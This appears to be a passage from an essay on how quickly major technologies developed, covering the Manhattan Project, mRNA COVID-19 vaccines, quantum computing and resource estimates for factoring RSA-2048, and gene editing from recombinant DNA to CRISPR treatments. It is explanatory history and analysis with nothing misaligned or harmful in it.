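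Even so, some steps had to wait for others. The physicists planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. When they got samples made in a reactor in 1944, they found that this plutonium gave off so many neutrons that a gun-type bomb would blow itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. They had to change to a much harder design, which squeezed the plutonium with explosives. Even a large team of brilliant people could not easily have found this out earlier, because they had no reactor-made plutonium to measure.

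The seven years also leave out the science that made the project possible. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, Ernest Rutherford worked out in 1911 that atoms have a nucleus, and James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. The next year Leo Szilard thought of using neutrons to start a chain reaction, but he still needed experiments to show which element would work. Enrico Fermi's team bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but misread the results. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken apart, but hardly anyone took the idea seriously. Better interpretation of the results might have brought the discovery of fission forward by four years.

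Nuclear electricity relied on the same physics but came much more slowly. According to Gross and colleagues, France got its first commercial nuclear power in 1959 and reached a fifth of its eventual peak capacity in 1980. Bento and Wilson attribute the speed of wartime technologies to military buyers who cared little about price, heavy spending on research, and firms sharing their patents and know-how. An electricity company has to care about price, so it needs a reactor that runs cheaply for decades, which is harder to develop than one that only has to make plutonium for a war.

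### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. About eleven months later, on 8 December, a patient in Britain received the first dose of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine given outside a trial. The mumps vaccine, usually cited as the previous record, took about four years to develop in the 1960s.

Designing the vaccine took very little of the eleven months. Moderna, whose vaccine worked the same way, settled its design within days of seeing the genome. Its first volunteer received a dose in March, and both companies began their large trials in late July. They had to give participants two doses several weeks apart and then wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Pfizer's final analysis of efficacy used 170 cases among more than 40,000 participants. Because the virus was spreading so widely, these cases built up in a few months, whereas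 the same trial for a rare disease could have taken years. American regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half the participants.

The companies and governments saved time mainly by combining or overlapping stages of testing, and by paying for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Some of that money was bound to be wasted. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, gave up on both of its candidates in January 2021 after disappointing early trials.

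The method was much older than the pandemic. These vaccines carry messenger RNA, a molecule that instructs cells to make a protein, in this case one from the virus's surface. In 1990 researchers injected messenger RNA into mice, and the animals' muscles made the protein it coded for. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically changing the RNA could stop it from setting off a harmful immune reaction. Other researchers developed tiny fatty particles to carry the RNA into cells, and researchers studying earlier coronaviruses had learned how to hold the surface protein in the right shape. Development took 30 years from the mouse experiment to the first ordinary patient, well above the median of 18 in Gross and colleagues' sample.

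A crash programme in the 1990s might have shortened those thirty years considerably. Karikó struggled to get grants for the research, and few companies were interested in an unproven kind of vaccine when existing kinds worked well. Since nobody tried to hurry, the history can't show how much of the delay came from hard scientific problems and how much from a lack of money and interest.

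## Quantum computing from proposal to error-corrected machines

Physicists proposed quantum computers around 1980, a decade before the first messenger RNA (mRNA) experiment in mice. Hundreds of millions of people have since received mRNA vaccines, but as of December 2026 nobody has built a quantum computer big enough for the calculations that chemists and codebreakers want to run. For most of that time the theory was far ahead of the machines, so it is easier than usual to see how much theoretical work achieved on its own.

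### The cost of writing out a quantum state

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a combination of the two, which is described by two numbers called amplitudes, one for each value. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability that measuring the qubit gives the corresponding value. Two qubits need four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, because their states can depend on each other in ways that separate descriptions of each qubit cannot capture. Three qubits need eight, and *n* qubits need 2ⁿ.

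Describing the state of 50 qubits takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ complex numbers, called amplitudes. Each normally takes up 16 bytes, so an ordinary computer needs about 18 petabytes to store them all, as much as 18,000 laptops with a terabyte each. A 51st qubit doubles this. At 300 qubits there are more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe. The electrons in a molecule cause the same problem, so chemists can calculate small molecules exactly but have to approximate larger ones. A quantum computer with 50 qubits doesn't need to store the amplitudes because its qubits are physically in the state that the amplitudes describe.

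The 2ⁿ scaling, too, limits only programs that write out the whole state. In 2026 researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago ran a calculation on 70 qubits, whose full state has about 10²¹ amplitudes. Manabe, Gu and Pan then calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published results in 37 minutes on 256 graphics processors (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). The qubits formed a line and interacted only with their neighbours, so the program could work from one end of the line to the other instead of forward in time. Its largest table held 2³⁵ numbers, which fits in the memory of eight processors.

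Measuring *n* qubits gives only *n* bits and destroys the rest of the state, so a quantum computer can't try every possible answer at once and report the right one. An algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do that well for only a few kinds of problem, mainly simulating molecules and materials, factoring large numbers, and solving some closely related problems in cryptography.

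The gain is much smaller for searches with no structure to exploit. A quantum computer needs about 800 steps to find one entry among a million, while a classical computer needs 500,000 on average. A puzzle with 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities would still take a quantum computer around 2⁵⁰ steps. Nobody knows a quantum algorithm that makes the hardest scheduling and routing problems easy, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

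### From Feynman's lecture to Shor's algorithm

In a 1981 lecture, Richard Feynman argued that since nature is quantum mechanical, a machine that simulates it should be quantum mechanical too. Yuri Manin had made a similar suggestion the year before, and Paul Benioff had shown that a computer could in principle run on the laws of quantum mechanics. They could build on Charles Bennett's work on reversible computing, because every quantum operation except measurement is reversible. David Deutsch described a general-purpose quantum computer in 1985. But few people worked on the subject, partly because nobody knew of an important use for it outside physics.

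In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. The RSA system, which protects much of the internet's traffic, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. In RSA-2048 the number has 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. The best known methods for ordinary computers would take far too long to factor a number of that size, whereas the number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows only polynomially with the number of digits.

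*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the algorithm factors a number such as 15. The algorithm starts with another number, say 7, and uses the remainders left when the powers of 7 are divided by 15. These go 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. The power halfway through the period, 7², leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers one below and one above that remainder, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. In general, these two numbers only share factors with the target, but an ordinary computer can extract those quickly. Some starting numbers fail, for example because their period is odd, but at least half of them work.

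For a 617-digit number the period can be hundreds of digits long, so listing the powers is impractical. A quantum computer puts qubits into a combination of all possible exponents and calculates the remainders for all of them together. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then makes the amplitudes cancel except near multiples of one over the period. A measurement gives a value near one of these multiples, and an ordinary computer can usually work out the period from it.

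### Error-correcting codes and what they cost

Factoring RSA-2048 takes billions of error-free operations, and according to Pappalardo and colleagues a machine without error correction can perform only thousands. In the mid-1990s many physicists, including Rolf Landauer, thought that errors would make large quantum computers impossible. Ordinary computers protect data by keeping copies and comparing them, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown qubit, and measuring it to check for errors destroys its state.

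Shor found a way round this in 1995, with a code that spreads the state of one qubit over nine. The computer measures only whether certain groups of qubits agree, which is enough to locate an error but reveals nothing about the stored state. Engineers call the protected qubit a logical qubit and the ones that make it up physical qubits.

The checks also use faulty qubits, so a larger code can correct more errors but has more parts that can fail. By 1997 several groups had proved that if the physical error rate is below some threshold, making the code larger removes errors faster than it adds them. This result, called the threshold theorem, means that engineers can use large numbers of fairly good qubits instead of perfect ones.

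The most studied code is the surface code, whose qubits sit on a square grid and interact only with their neighbours. Its error rate is roughly

*p*_L = 0.1 × (*p*/*p*_th)^((*d*+1)/2)

where *p* is the error rate of the physical qubits, *p*_th is the threshold and *d*, the distance, is the length of the grid's side. A logical qubit takes about 2*d*² physical ones, half to hold the state and half to make the checks.

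With a physical error rate of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.01, the ratio is a tenth, so each increase of two in the distance *d* cuts the logical error rate by a factor of ten. Reaching a logical error rate of 10⁻¹² requires (*d* + 1)/2 to equal 11, so *d* is 21 and each logical qubit needs 882 physical qubits.

The number of physical qubits needed depends heavily on their quality. At a physical error rate of 0.005, which is half the threshold, the same target requires a distance of 73 and more than 10,000 physical qubits. At 0.0001, it requires a distance of 11 and 242 physical qubits. Engineers can therefore make the machine smaller by improving its qubits, and a laboratory that can't improve them can partly compensate by building more.

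### Years between paper and laboratory

The main results on paper reached the laboratory after very different delays:

| Result on paper | First demonstration | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Shor's algorithm, 1994 | Factoring 15 with seven qubits, 2001 | 7 |
| A gate between two trapped ions, 1995 | The same gate with two calcium ions, 2003 | 8 |
| Error-correcting codes, 1995 | A three-qubit code, 1998 | 3 |
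| Threshold theorem, 1997 | A surface code that gets better as it grows, 2024 | 27 |
| Magic-state cultivation, 2024 | The method working on a Google chip, 2026 | 2 |

Experimenters could demonstrate a small error-correcting code within a few years because it needed only a handful of qubits and didn't have to work very well. Factoring 15 was a similar demonstration. It used seven qubits, which were atomic nuclei in a liquid of specially made molecules. The signal from such a liquid fades quickly as the number of qubits rises, so the method wouldn't work for a large machine.

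The 27-year gap was mostly due to hardware. Showing that a larger surface code is better takes around a hundred qubits on one chip, nearly all with error rates well below the threshold. In 1999 the first superconducting qubit, a tiny circuit cooled almost to absolute zero, kept its state for a few nanoseconds. For a 2026 IBM chip, researchers could match their results by assuming that qubits kept their state for about 170 microseconds, tens of thousands of times longer. This improvement required new circuit designs, cleaner materials and surfaces, and better shielding from stray radiation. The best superconducting gates reached error rates below one percent only around 2014. In 2023 Google's distance-5 code was barely better than its distance-3 code. In 2024 its 105-qubit Willow chip ran a code whose error rate roughly halved with each increase in distance.

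Magic-state cultivation takes fewer resources than earlier methods to prepare the special states that an error-corrected computer uses up in some of its operations. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* dates the method's demonstration on Willow to October 2026, two years after theorists proposed it. This is only one case, but it suggests that new ideas in this field get tested quickly once a good enough machine exists.

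### Breaking RSA-2048 with fewer qubits

In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that factoring RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. They assumed a grid of qubits with connections only between neighbours, an error rate of 0.1 percent per gate and one microsecond for each round of error checks. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) kept the same hardware assumptions and lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits, with a runtime of less than a week.

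Much of the saving came from a new way of doing the arithmetic. Researchers had widely assumed that calculating with remainders on division by an *n*-bit number required at least *n* logical qubits to hold the results. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to use far fewer. Their method represents a big number by its remainders on division by many small primes. For example, 99 is the only whole number below 221 that leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17. The computer can handle one small prime at a time, reusing the same qubits, and add each result to a running total. The total keeps only the leading digits, which are enough to find the period.

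The method at first used about a sixth as many logical qubits as the 2019 design but roughly a thousand times as many Toffoli gates, which are basic logic operations that take a lot of resources to protect from errors. Gidney cut the number of gates more than a hundredfold. He also packed idle logical qubits into a denser code and used magic-state cultivation to save space. The final design needs 1,399 logical qubits, compared with 6,189 in 2019.

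Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, improved the design again in November 2026. Every small prime in Gidney's version looks up its own table of numbers, but all the lookups use the same address. They let several primes share one lookup, which saves gates at the cost of some extra qubits. The table compares estimates with the same assumptions about the hardware, and the last column multiplies the number of qubits by the time:

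| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | 4.6 days | under 4.7 million |
| Sharma and Lau, 2026, under a million qubits | 997,000 | 2.7 days | 2.7 million |
| Sharma and Lau, 2026, fastest | 3.2 million | 16 hours | 2.2 million |

The number of qubits fell twentyfold between 2019 and 2025, but on these figures qubit-days fell by less than about a third, because the smaller machine has to run about fourteen times longer. Part of the later improvement comes from the way Sharma and Lau calculate run time. Their method gives 3.1 days for Gidney's design, so at that size their circuit is only about 14 percent faster.

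The twentyfold reduction is still an achievement, and the clearest example in this history of theoretical work reducing the hardware needed. An engineer who can build a million qubits but not 20 million cares much more about the size of the machine than about waiting a few extra days, and in 2019 nobody knew how to cut the number of qubits that far by accepting a longer run.

Circuits may still have considerable room for improvement. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used large language models to search for better circuits and cut the number of Toffoli gates by up to 78.6 percent compared with Gidney's design, though with more logical qubits. Sharma and Lau also used AI agents.

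Other teams have reached far lower estimates by assuming different hardware. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) estimated fewer than 100,000 qubits and about a month, assuming the same error rate and speed as Gidney. Their codes store many logical qubits together but need connections between distant qubits. In *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight*, Webster and Peham (2026) adapted the design to superconducting chips, whose connections must all be fixed during manufacture, and estimated about 120,000 qubits. In October the company behind Pinnacle released a version that it expects to need 99,000 superconducting qubits and five days.

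Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at the French company Alice & Bob, reduced the estimate to 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Their "cat qubits" suffer very few bit-flips, which turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, so the code only has to correct the other main kind of error. But the estimate assumes each qubit goes about a hundred years between bit-flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If that interval is only an hour, the machine needs about 45,000 qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain and colleagues, 2026) gives a still lower qubit count, using neutral atoms. Sharma and Lau calculate, though, that two of its compact designs would take about 25 and 110 years to factor RSA-2048. A separate design that does more work in parallel would take 97 days.

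These smaller machines may be no easier to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a chip with complicated long-range connections could be harder to make with low error rates than a larger chip with simple ones. For breaking another common kind of encryption, it favours half a million qubits on a plain grid over a Pinnacle-style machine with fewer than 100,000. A lower estimate saves engineers work if it comes from a better algorithm for the same hardware, but if it comes from assuming better hardware, it may only shift their work from making many qubits to making very good ones.

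Quantum computers may be used for chemistry before factoring. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that an energy calculation for FeMoco, a cluster of atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, would take 6,808 cat qubits and about 24 hours. Chemists want to understand that process because industry uses a lot of energy to make ammonia.

### Machines in December 2026

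The best error-correction result so far comes from Helios, a computer with 98 trapped ions built by the company Quantinuum. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored a logical qubit in colour codes, relatives of the surface code, of three sizes:

| Distance | Physical qubits | Logical errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 550 |
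| 5 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 |

Each step up in distance cut the error rate about twelvefold. If that continued, an error rate of 10⁻¹² would require a distance of 21 and about 660 ions per logical qubit. This is a long extrapolation from very few errors, since the largest code failed only three times in 29,000 runs of twenty cycles each. Lavasani and colleagues worked out the corrections after the runs finished, though some of the decoding programs they tried were fast enough to keep up with the machine.

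Storing one logical qubit took up most of Helios, and a useful computer needs hundreds or thousands that can work together. Work on combining logical qubits is at an earlier stage. At distance 5, Lavasani and colleagues ran operations on two logical qubits with about 70 errors per million. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes another Helios experiment that stored two logical qubits in a single block, with about 46 errors per million for each qubit in each cycle.

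Trapped ions make few errors but work slowly. Webster, Berent and colleagues consider ions that take a millisecond per cycle, a thousand times longer than they assume for superconducting chips. They estimate that factoring RSA-2048 in a month would take 2.7 million of these qubits, even if the ions made ten times fewer errors. Superconducting chips are fast enough, but their error rates aren't quite low enough yet. IBM's results with the 2026 chip fit an error rate of about 0.18 percent for two-qubit gates, using qubits the researchers had selected for their quality. The factoring estimates assume a rate of 0.1 percent across a million qubits.

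The IBM and Chicago experiment received a lot of attention for a different reason. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, described it as a calculation with 70 error-corrected logical qubits that ordinary supercomputers could not reproduce. Rojas was describing the original version, which Manabe and colleagues had already simulated in August. Martiel, Chung and colleagues then changed the experiment. In the current version of *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), they use 64 logical qubits arranged in a ring, so a simulation can no longer work from one end of a line to the other. Nobody has yet simulated this version, though someone may find a better method.

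Calling the machine "error-corrected" is also too generous, because it could detect many errors but not correct them. It used 76 physical qubits for 64 logical ones, whereas Helios used 73 for one, and twelve extra qubits are not enough for correction. The researchers instead discarded every run with a detected error, keeping about one in 2,600, which made the effective error rate about ten times lower. However, the fraction of runs they can keep shrinks as a calculation gets longer, and Martiel and colleagues accept that error detection alone cannot scale indefinitely. The calculation, which samples the output of a random circuit, has no practical use. The researchers chose it because it is hard for ordinary computers.

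Companies promise much larger machines soon. Quantinuum aims to have a fault-tolerant computer, one that keeps correcting its errors throughout a calculation, by 2029. Quantum Brief lists 50 milestones from 21 companies, which have delivered 27 and missed two, with 21 still outstanding. This record is little help in judging whether 2029 is realistic. Several of the delivered milestones are dated to the day the company announced its success, so they don't show that anyone predicted it in advance. Some are product launches or rely on the company's own claims. The harder targets often have no deadline. In 2023 Google announced that it would build a logical qubit with one error per million operations and eventually a machine with a million physical qubits, and Quantum Brief gives no date for either.

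### Where the decades went

Feynman gave his lecture 45 years ago. My rough division is meaningless unless the reader knows how the categories overlap, so it helps to take the periods in turn.

From 1981 to 1997, work on quantum computing was mainly theoretical. Shor's algorithm came only after thirteen years, although it needed no new equipment, and error-correcting codes and the threshold theorem followed within three more. This later pace suggests that the algorithm could have come much sooner if more people had worked on the subject in the 1980s. Because so few did, it is hard to say whether the delay was due to the difficulty of the ideas or to a lack of interest and money.

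From 1997 to 2024 the main obstacle was making good enough qubits, and better theory would have helped less with this. An engineer given Gidney's design in 1997 would have had a much smaller machine to aim for, but no qubits nearly good enough to build it. Researchers had to make a chip, cool it, measure it and find out what was wrong before they knew what to change in the next one.

Money mattered throughout, but there was no period when researchers were only waiting for it. Large companies began investing heavily only in the 2010s. A much bigger programme in 2000 could have tried more materials and designs at once, which might have saved five or ten years, though nobody can check this.

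On that basis, ideas account for perhaps 15 of the 45 years, materials and fabrication for 20 to 25, and shortage of funding for 5 to 10. Any of these figures could easily be wrong by a decade. Quantum computers still have no clear practical use 28 years after the first two-qubit calculations in 1998. Gross and colleagues found a median of 18 years from prototype to first sale.

The division also makes ideas and hardware look more separate than they are. Ions in Helios sometimes slip out of the two energy levels that represent 0 and 1, and Lavasani and colleagues worked out a sequence of laser pulses that pushes them back. Adding this sequence made the distance-5 code about eight times more reliable. They also noticed that some error checks failed too often in certain rounds, traced this to a mistake in how the machine tracked its qubits, and fixed it in software. Both repairs required new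 ideas rather than new materials, but the second depended on data that only the running machine could produce.

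## Genetic modification from cut DNA to treated patients

When Quantinuum's researchers traced a fault in Helios to a software mistake, they could correct it and run the machine again. Geneticists rarely get an answer so quickly, because they usually have to wait for something to grow, such as a dish of cells or a litter of mice. CRISPR is a well-known example for the other side of the argument. Biologists first read a CRISPR sequence in 1987, but nobody turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool until 2012, and some people conclude that biologists lacked only the idea in between.

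### What breeders cannot do

Breeders choose among variants that arise by chance, for example when a cell miscopies a letter of its DNA. In mammals, a given letter changes in roughly one of every hundred million copies that parents pass on, so a breeder who needed one particular change might have to search more than a hundred million animals. Plant breeders have used radiation for about a century to produce more mutations, but they can't choose which ones it produces.

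Crossing plants also transfers many genes at once. Suppose a wild wheat resists a disease and farmed wheat does not. A cross between them gets half its DNA from the wild parent, and each further cross with farmed wheat halves that share on average. After six more crosses the wild share is just under 1 percent, though wild genes close to the useful one tend to be inherited with it. Breeders can't move genes at all between species that can't produce offspring together.

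Genetic modification avoids these problems, but it hasn't replaced breeding, partly because traits such as yield depend on many genes that each have a small effect, and nobody knows which changes to make. It is most valuable where breeding can't help, such as in treating a patient who already has a genetic disease.

### Cutting and joining DNA

Bacteria defend themselves with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence, such as GAATTC, occurs. In the early 1970s biologists began using these enzymes to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. They used the same enzyme to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA and to cut open a small ring of bacterial DNA. The cut ends match, so they stick together, and another enzyme seals the joins. Bacteria that take up the ring then copy it as they multiply.

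Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer moved genes into bacteria this way in 1973. Only nine years later, in 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. It helped that patients were already injecting insulin from pigs and cows, so the new product had a ready market, and that bacteria were much easier to modify than patients.

Restriction enzymes of this kind can't change one chosen gene inside a human cell. A six-letter sequence turns up by chance about once in every 4⁶ = 4,096 letters, so an enzyme that recognizes one would cut the human genome, with its three billion letters, in about 700,000 places. Picking out a single place takes a sequence of at least 16 letters, since 4¹⁶ is about 4.3 billion.

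Early gene therapy therefore added genes without controlling where in the genome they went. UCSF Magazine's *Genome Editing* describes how researchers delete a virus's harmful genes, splice in a healthy human gene, and use the virus to carry it into the patient's cells. The faulty copy stays in place, and the new one ends up wherever the virus inserts it.

In the late 1980s biologists learned to replace a chosen gene in mice. They gave cells a modified copy of the gene, and a few cells swapped it for their own. According to *The Heroes of CRISPR* (Lander, 2016), this worked in about one cell in a million, and researchers then had to find that cell. In the mid-1990s they discovered that cutting both strands of the DNA at the target made the swap far more likely, because the cell has to repair the break and may use the supplied copy as a pattern. They then needed a way to cut DNA at any place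 they chose.

### From redesigned proteins to a short RNA

Zinc-finger nucleases were the first general way to cut DNA at a chosen site. A zinc finger is a small piece of protein that binds to about three letters of DNA, so a row of three fingers recognises nine letters. Biologists attached the fingers to the cutting part of a restriction enzyme, which works only in pairs, so two of these proteins together recognise 18 letters. By 2005 a group at the company Sangamo had corrected a disease mutation in human cells. But neighbouring fingers affect how well each other binds, and designs that should have worked often failed.

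In late 2009 two groups described how proteins called TALEs, from a bacterium that infects plants, recognise DNA. Each module in a TALE matches one letter of DNA, largely regardless of its neighbours. This made TALENs, which are TALEs with a cutting part attached, much easier to design, though researchers still had to build new proteins for every target.

CRISPR uses the same protein for every gene, and researchers change the target by ordering a different piece of RNA. Bacteria store short pieces of DNA, called spacers, from viruses that have attacked them, and copy these spacers into RNA. A protein called Cas9 binds one of these RNAs. When Cas9 meets a certain marker a few DNA letters long, and the 20 letters beside it match the RNA, it cuts both strands. The cell may then rejoin the ends with a few letters missing, which usually disables the gene, or it may copy in a new sequence the researcher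 supplied.

In 2012, teams led by Virginijus Siksnys and by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna separately showed that they could direct Cas9 this way in a test tube. In January 2013, the laboratories of Feng Zhang and George Church reported editing human cells.

| Method | What each new target requires | Typical time | Rough cost of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA with gene replacement, late 1980s | A long DNA copy of the gene and a search for the rare cell that takes it up | A year or more for an altered mouse | No standard price, mostly labour |
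| Zinc fingers, 2000s | Two new proteins that need much trial and error | Months | $5,000 or more from a supplier |
| TALENs, from 2010 | Two new proteins built from standard modules | One to two weeks | Hundreds of dollars |
| CRISPR, from 2012 | A new piece of RNA | Days | About $30 |

These figures are approximate, and the last three rows cover only making the cutting tool. Researchers still have to test whether the edit has the intended effect, which for a medical treatment takes far longer than designing the tool.

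### From the first trial to approved treatments

UCSF Magazine dates the first attempt at gene therapy to 1989, when American doctors put a marker gene into cancer patients' immune cells, but only to track where the cells went. The first authorised attempt to treat a disease came in September 1990, when doctors gave a four-year-old girl with a severe immune deficiency her own blood cells with a working gene added. She also kept taking a drug for the condition, so it is hard to say how much the gene helped.

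Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania for an inherited liver disease, which he was controlling with diet and medicine. In September 1999 doctors injected him with a virus carrying a healthy gene. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. None of the 17 volunteers treated before him had died. Regulators later found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules, for example by not promptly reporting serious side effects in earlier volunteers.

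The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and the government tightened its monitoring of trials elsewhere. Investors and some researchers left the field. Other researchers turned to viruses that provoke a weaker immune response, and several later treatments use these. The death probably delayed gene therapy, but nobody can say by how many years, because the viruses available in 1999 weren't good enough for most diseases anyway. In December 2017, the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness.

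CRISPR took eleven years to go from the test tube to an approved treatment. Britain approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, in November 2023, and the FDA (2023) approved it for sickle cell patients aged 12 and over on 8 December. Doctors take stem cells from the patient's blood and edit them to make fetal haemoglobin, which babies produce before birth and which keeps red cells from becoming sickle-shaped. They destroy the patient's remaining marrow with chemotherapy, then return the edited cells. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe attack of pain. On 1 July 2026 the FDA (2026) extended the approval to children from the age of two.

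A treatment for a single baby took much less time to develop. KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and often kills in infancy. Doctors designed a version of CRISPR that changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and packed it into fatty particles like those in the COVID-19 vaccines. They tested it in cells, in mice with his mutation and in monkeys. The FDA took about a week to authorise it, and he received his first dose in February 2025, roughly six months after the work began. He could then eat more protein and take less medicine, but doctors can't measure exactly how much the editing contributed because there was only one patient and no comparison group.

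The team needed only six months because it did many of the steps at once and reused parts that other people had spent years developing. Regulators are now trying to make such reuse routine. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA proposed a framework for approving therapies that help different groups of patients with the same disease. Patients with different mutations in one gene might need different guide RNAs, for example, but could share the protein and the particles that carry it. BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* also lists an FDA plan for testing personalised treatments and a company, Aurora, that hopes to use it.

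As of December 2026, the FDA has not approved any CRISPR medicine that edits cells inside the body. Intellia's lonvo-z is the closest to approval. It disables a liver gene to prevent attacks of hereditary angioedema, a disease that causes sudden and sometimes fatal swelling. Cohn, Gurugama and colleagues (2026), in *Lonvoguran Ziclumeran*, describe the final trial, which gave two-thirds of the patients a single infusion of the drug and the rest a placebo, and counted attacks from week 5 to week 28. Nexithon Technologies' *The First CRISPR Drug That Edits You From the Inside* (2026) reports 87 percent fewer attacks and an FDA decision due by 10 March 2027. It also notes that few people have received the drug and that nobody can reverse the edit.

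### How long living things take

Some waits in this research depend on how fast cells and bodies work, and a better design doesn't directly shorten them. The durations below are typical, but there are many exceptions.

| Wait | Typical length | How researchers have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria doubling in number | 20 to 30 minutes | Rarely a problem |
| Growing a colony from one edited human cell | 3 to 4 weeks | Editing so many cells at once that they can often skip this step |
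| One generation of mice | About 10 weeks | Editing fertilised eggs, which takes fewer generations |
| One generation of wheat | 4 to 6 months | Growing plants under 22 hours of light a day, which takes about 2 months |
| One generation of monkeys | 4 to 5 years | Testing safety in adult animals, without breeding them |
| Seeing whether a treatment helps | 6 months to several years | Measuring a substance in the blood that changes before the symptoms do |
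| Looking for late harms | Up to 15 years | Using sequencing to spot dangerous cells earlier |

A human cell in a dish divides about once a day, so growing a million cells from one takes twenty doublings, or nearly three weeks. Nobody has made human cells divide much faster, but researchers no longer always have to isolate one edited cell and grow a colony from it, as they did when an edit worked in only one cell in a million. If an edit works in most of the cells, they can often study the whole dish within days.

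Mouse research changed in a similar way. With the older method, researchers edited embryonic cells, produced mice with the change in only some of their tissues, and bred them for two more generations to get animals with two altered copies of the gene. With CRISPR, they can inject a fertilised egg and sometimes have such an animal at birth, three weeks later. Each pregnancy takes as long as before, but the project needs fewer of them. Wheat is unusual because breeders have made the plant itself grow faster.

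Waiting for late harms is the hardest delay to avoid. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London used a virus to insert a gene into the blood stem cells of 20 boys born without a working immune system. Most recovered, but five developed leukaemia two to six years after treatment, and one of those five died. In these five boys, the virus had inserted the gene beside one that can cause cancer. Researchers had known this could happen but thought it very unlikely, and they learned how likely it was only by following treated children.

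The FDA recommends following patients for up to 15 years after gene editing, but it approved Casgevy when many of the trial's patients had only a year or two of follow-up. How much of this follow-up counts towards development time therefore depends on the risk that doctors and patients will accept, which is higher for a fatal disease than for a mild one. The benefit can also be slow to appear. The Biotech Times' *Ultragenyx wins FDA approval for FAYUVI in Sanfilippo syndrome Type A* (2026) reports that eight years of follow-up supported the approval of a gene therapy for a disease that gradually destroys children's mental abilities. Doctors had to compare the treated children with untreated children, whose abilities decline over years.

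### Could CRISPR have come earlier?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei accepts that processes in cells and animals run at a fixed speed, but argues that major discoveries in biology often came years later than they could have. His main example is CRISPR, and he writes that biologists had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for gene editing. If so, a cleverer reader of the 1987 paper might have saved most of those years.

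In the 1980s, though, biologists knew CRISPR only as a DNA sequence and had no idea that it belonged to an immune system. Yoshizumi Ishino, who found it in the bacterium *E. coli*, recounts the discovery in Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018), *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*. Reading the stretch of DNA took several months, whereas a laboratory can now do it in a day. The stretch contained five copies of a repeated sequence, separated by spacers that were all different, and the databases held nothing like it.

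Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist in Alicante, worked out in 2003 what the spacers were. According to Lander, Mojica compared 4,500 of them with all the DNA sequences in public databases. Only 88 resembled known sequences, and two-thirds of those matched viruses or other invading DNA. One matched a virus that infects many *E. coli* strains, but not the strain carrying that spacer. Mojica had tried the same search before and found nothing because the databases were too small.

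Even in 2003, only about one spacer in fifty had a match. The five repeats found in 1987 had four spacers between them. If each spacer had a one-in-fifty chance, someone comparing all four with the databases of 2003 would have had roughly an 8 percent chance of finding any match. The chance was far lower in 1990, when GenBank, the main public database, held about 50 million letters of DNA, compared with more than 30 billion in 2003. A brilliant biologist might have guessed that the spacers came from viruses, but could not have checked because nobody had yet sequenced those viruses.

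Other things were missing in 1990 too:

| What researchers had by 2012 | Situation in 1990 | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to make proteins in bacteria and RNA in a test tube | Available | Before 1990 |
| Evidence that a cut helps to replace genes in mammals | Missing | Mid-1990s |
| The genes beside the repeats, including the one for Cas9 | No complete genome of any bacterium | 2002 to 2005 |
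| Enough sequences to identify the spacers | Far too few | About 2003 |
| Proof that the system cuts DNA | Missing | 2008 to 2010 |
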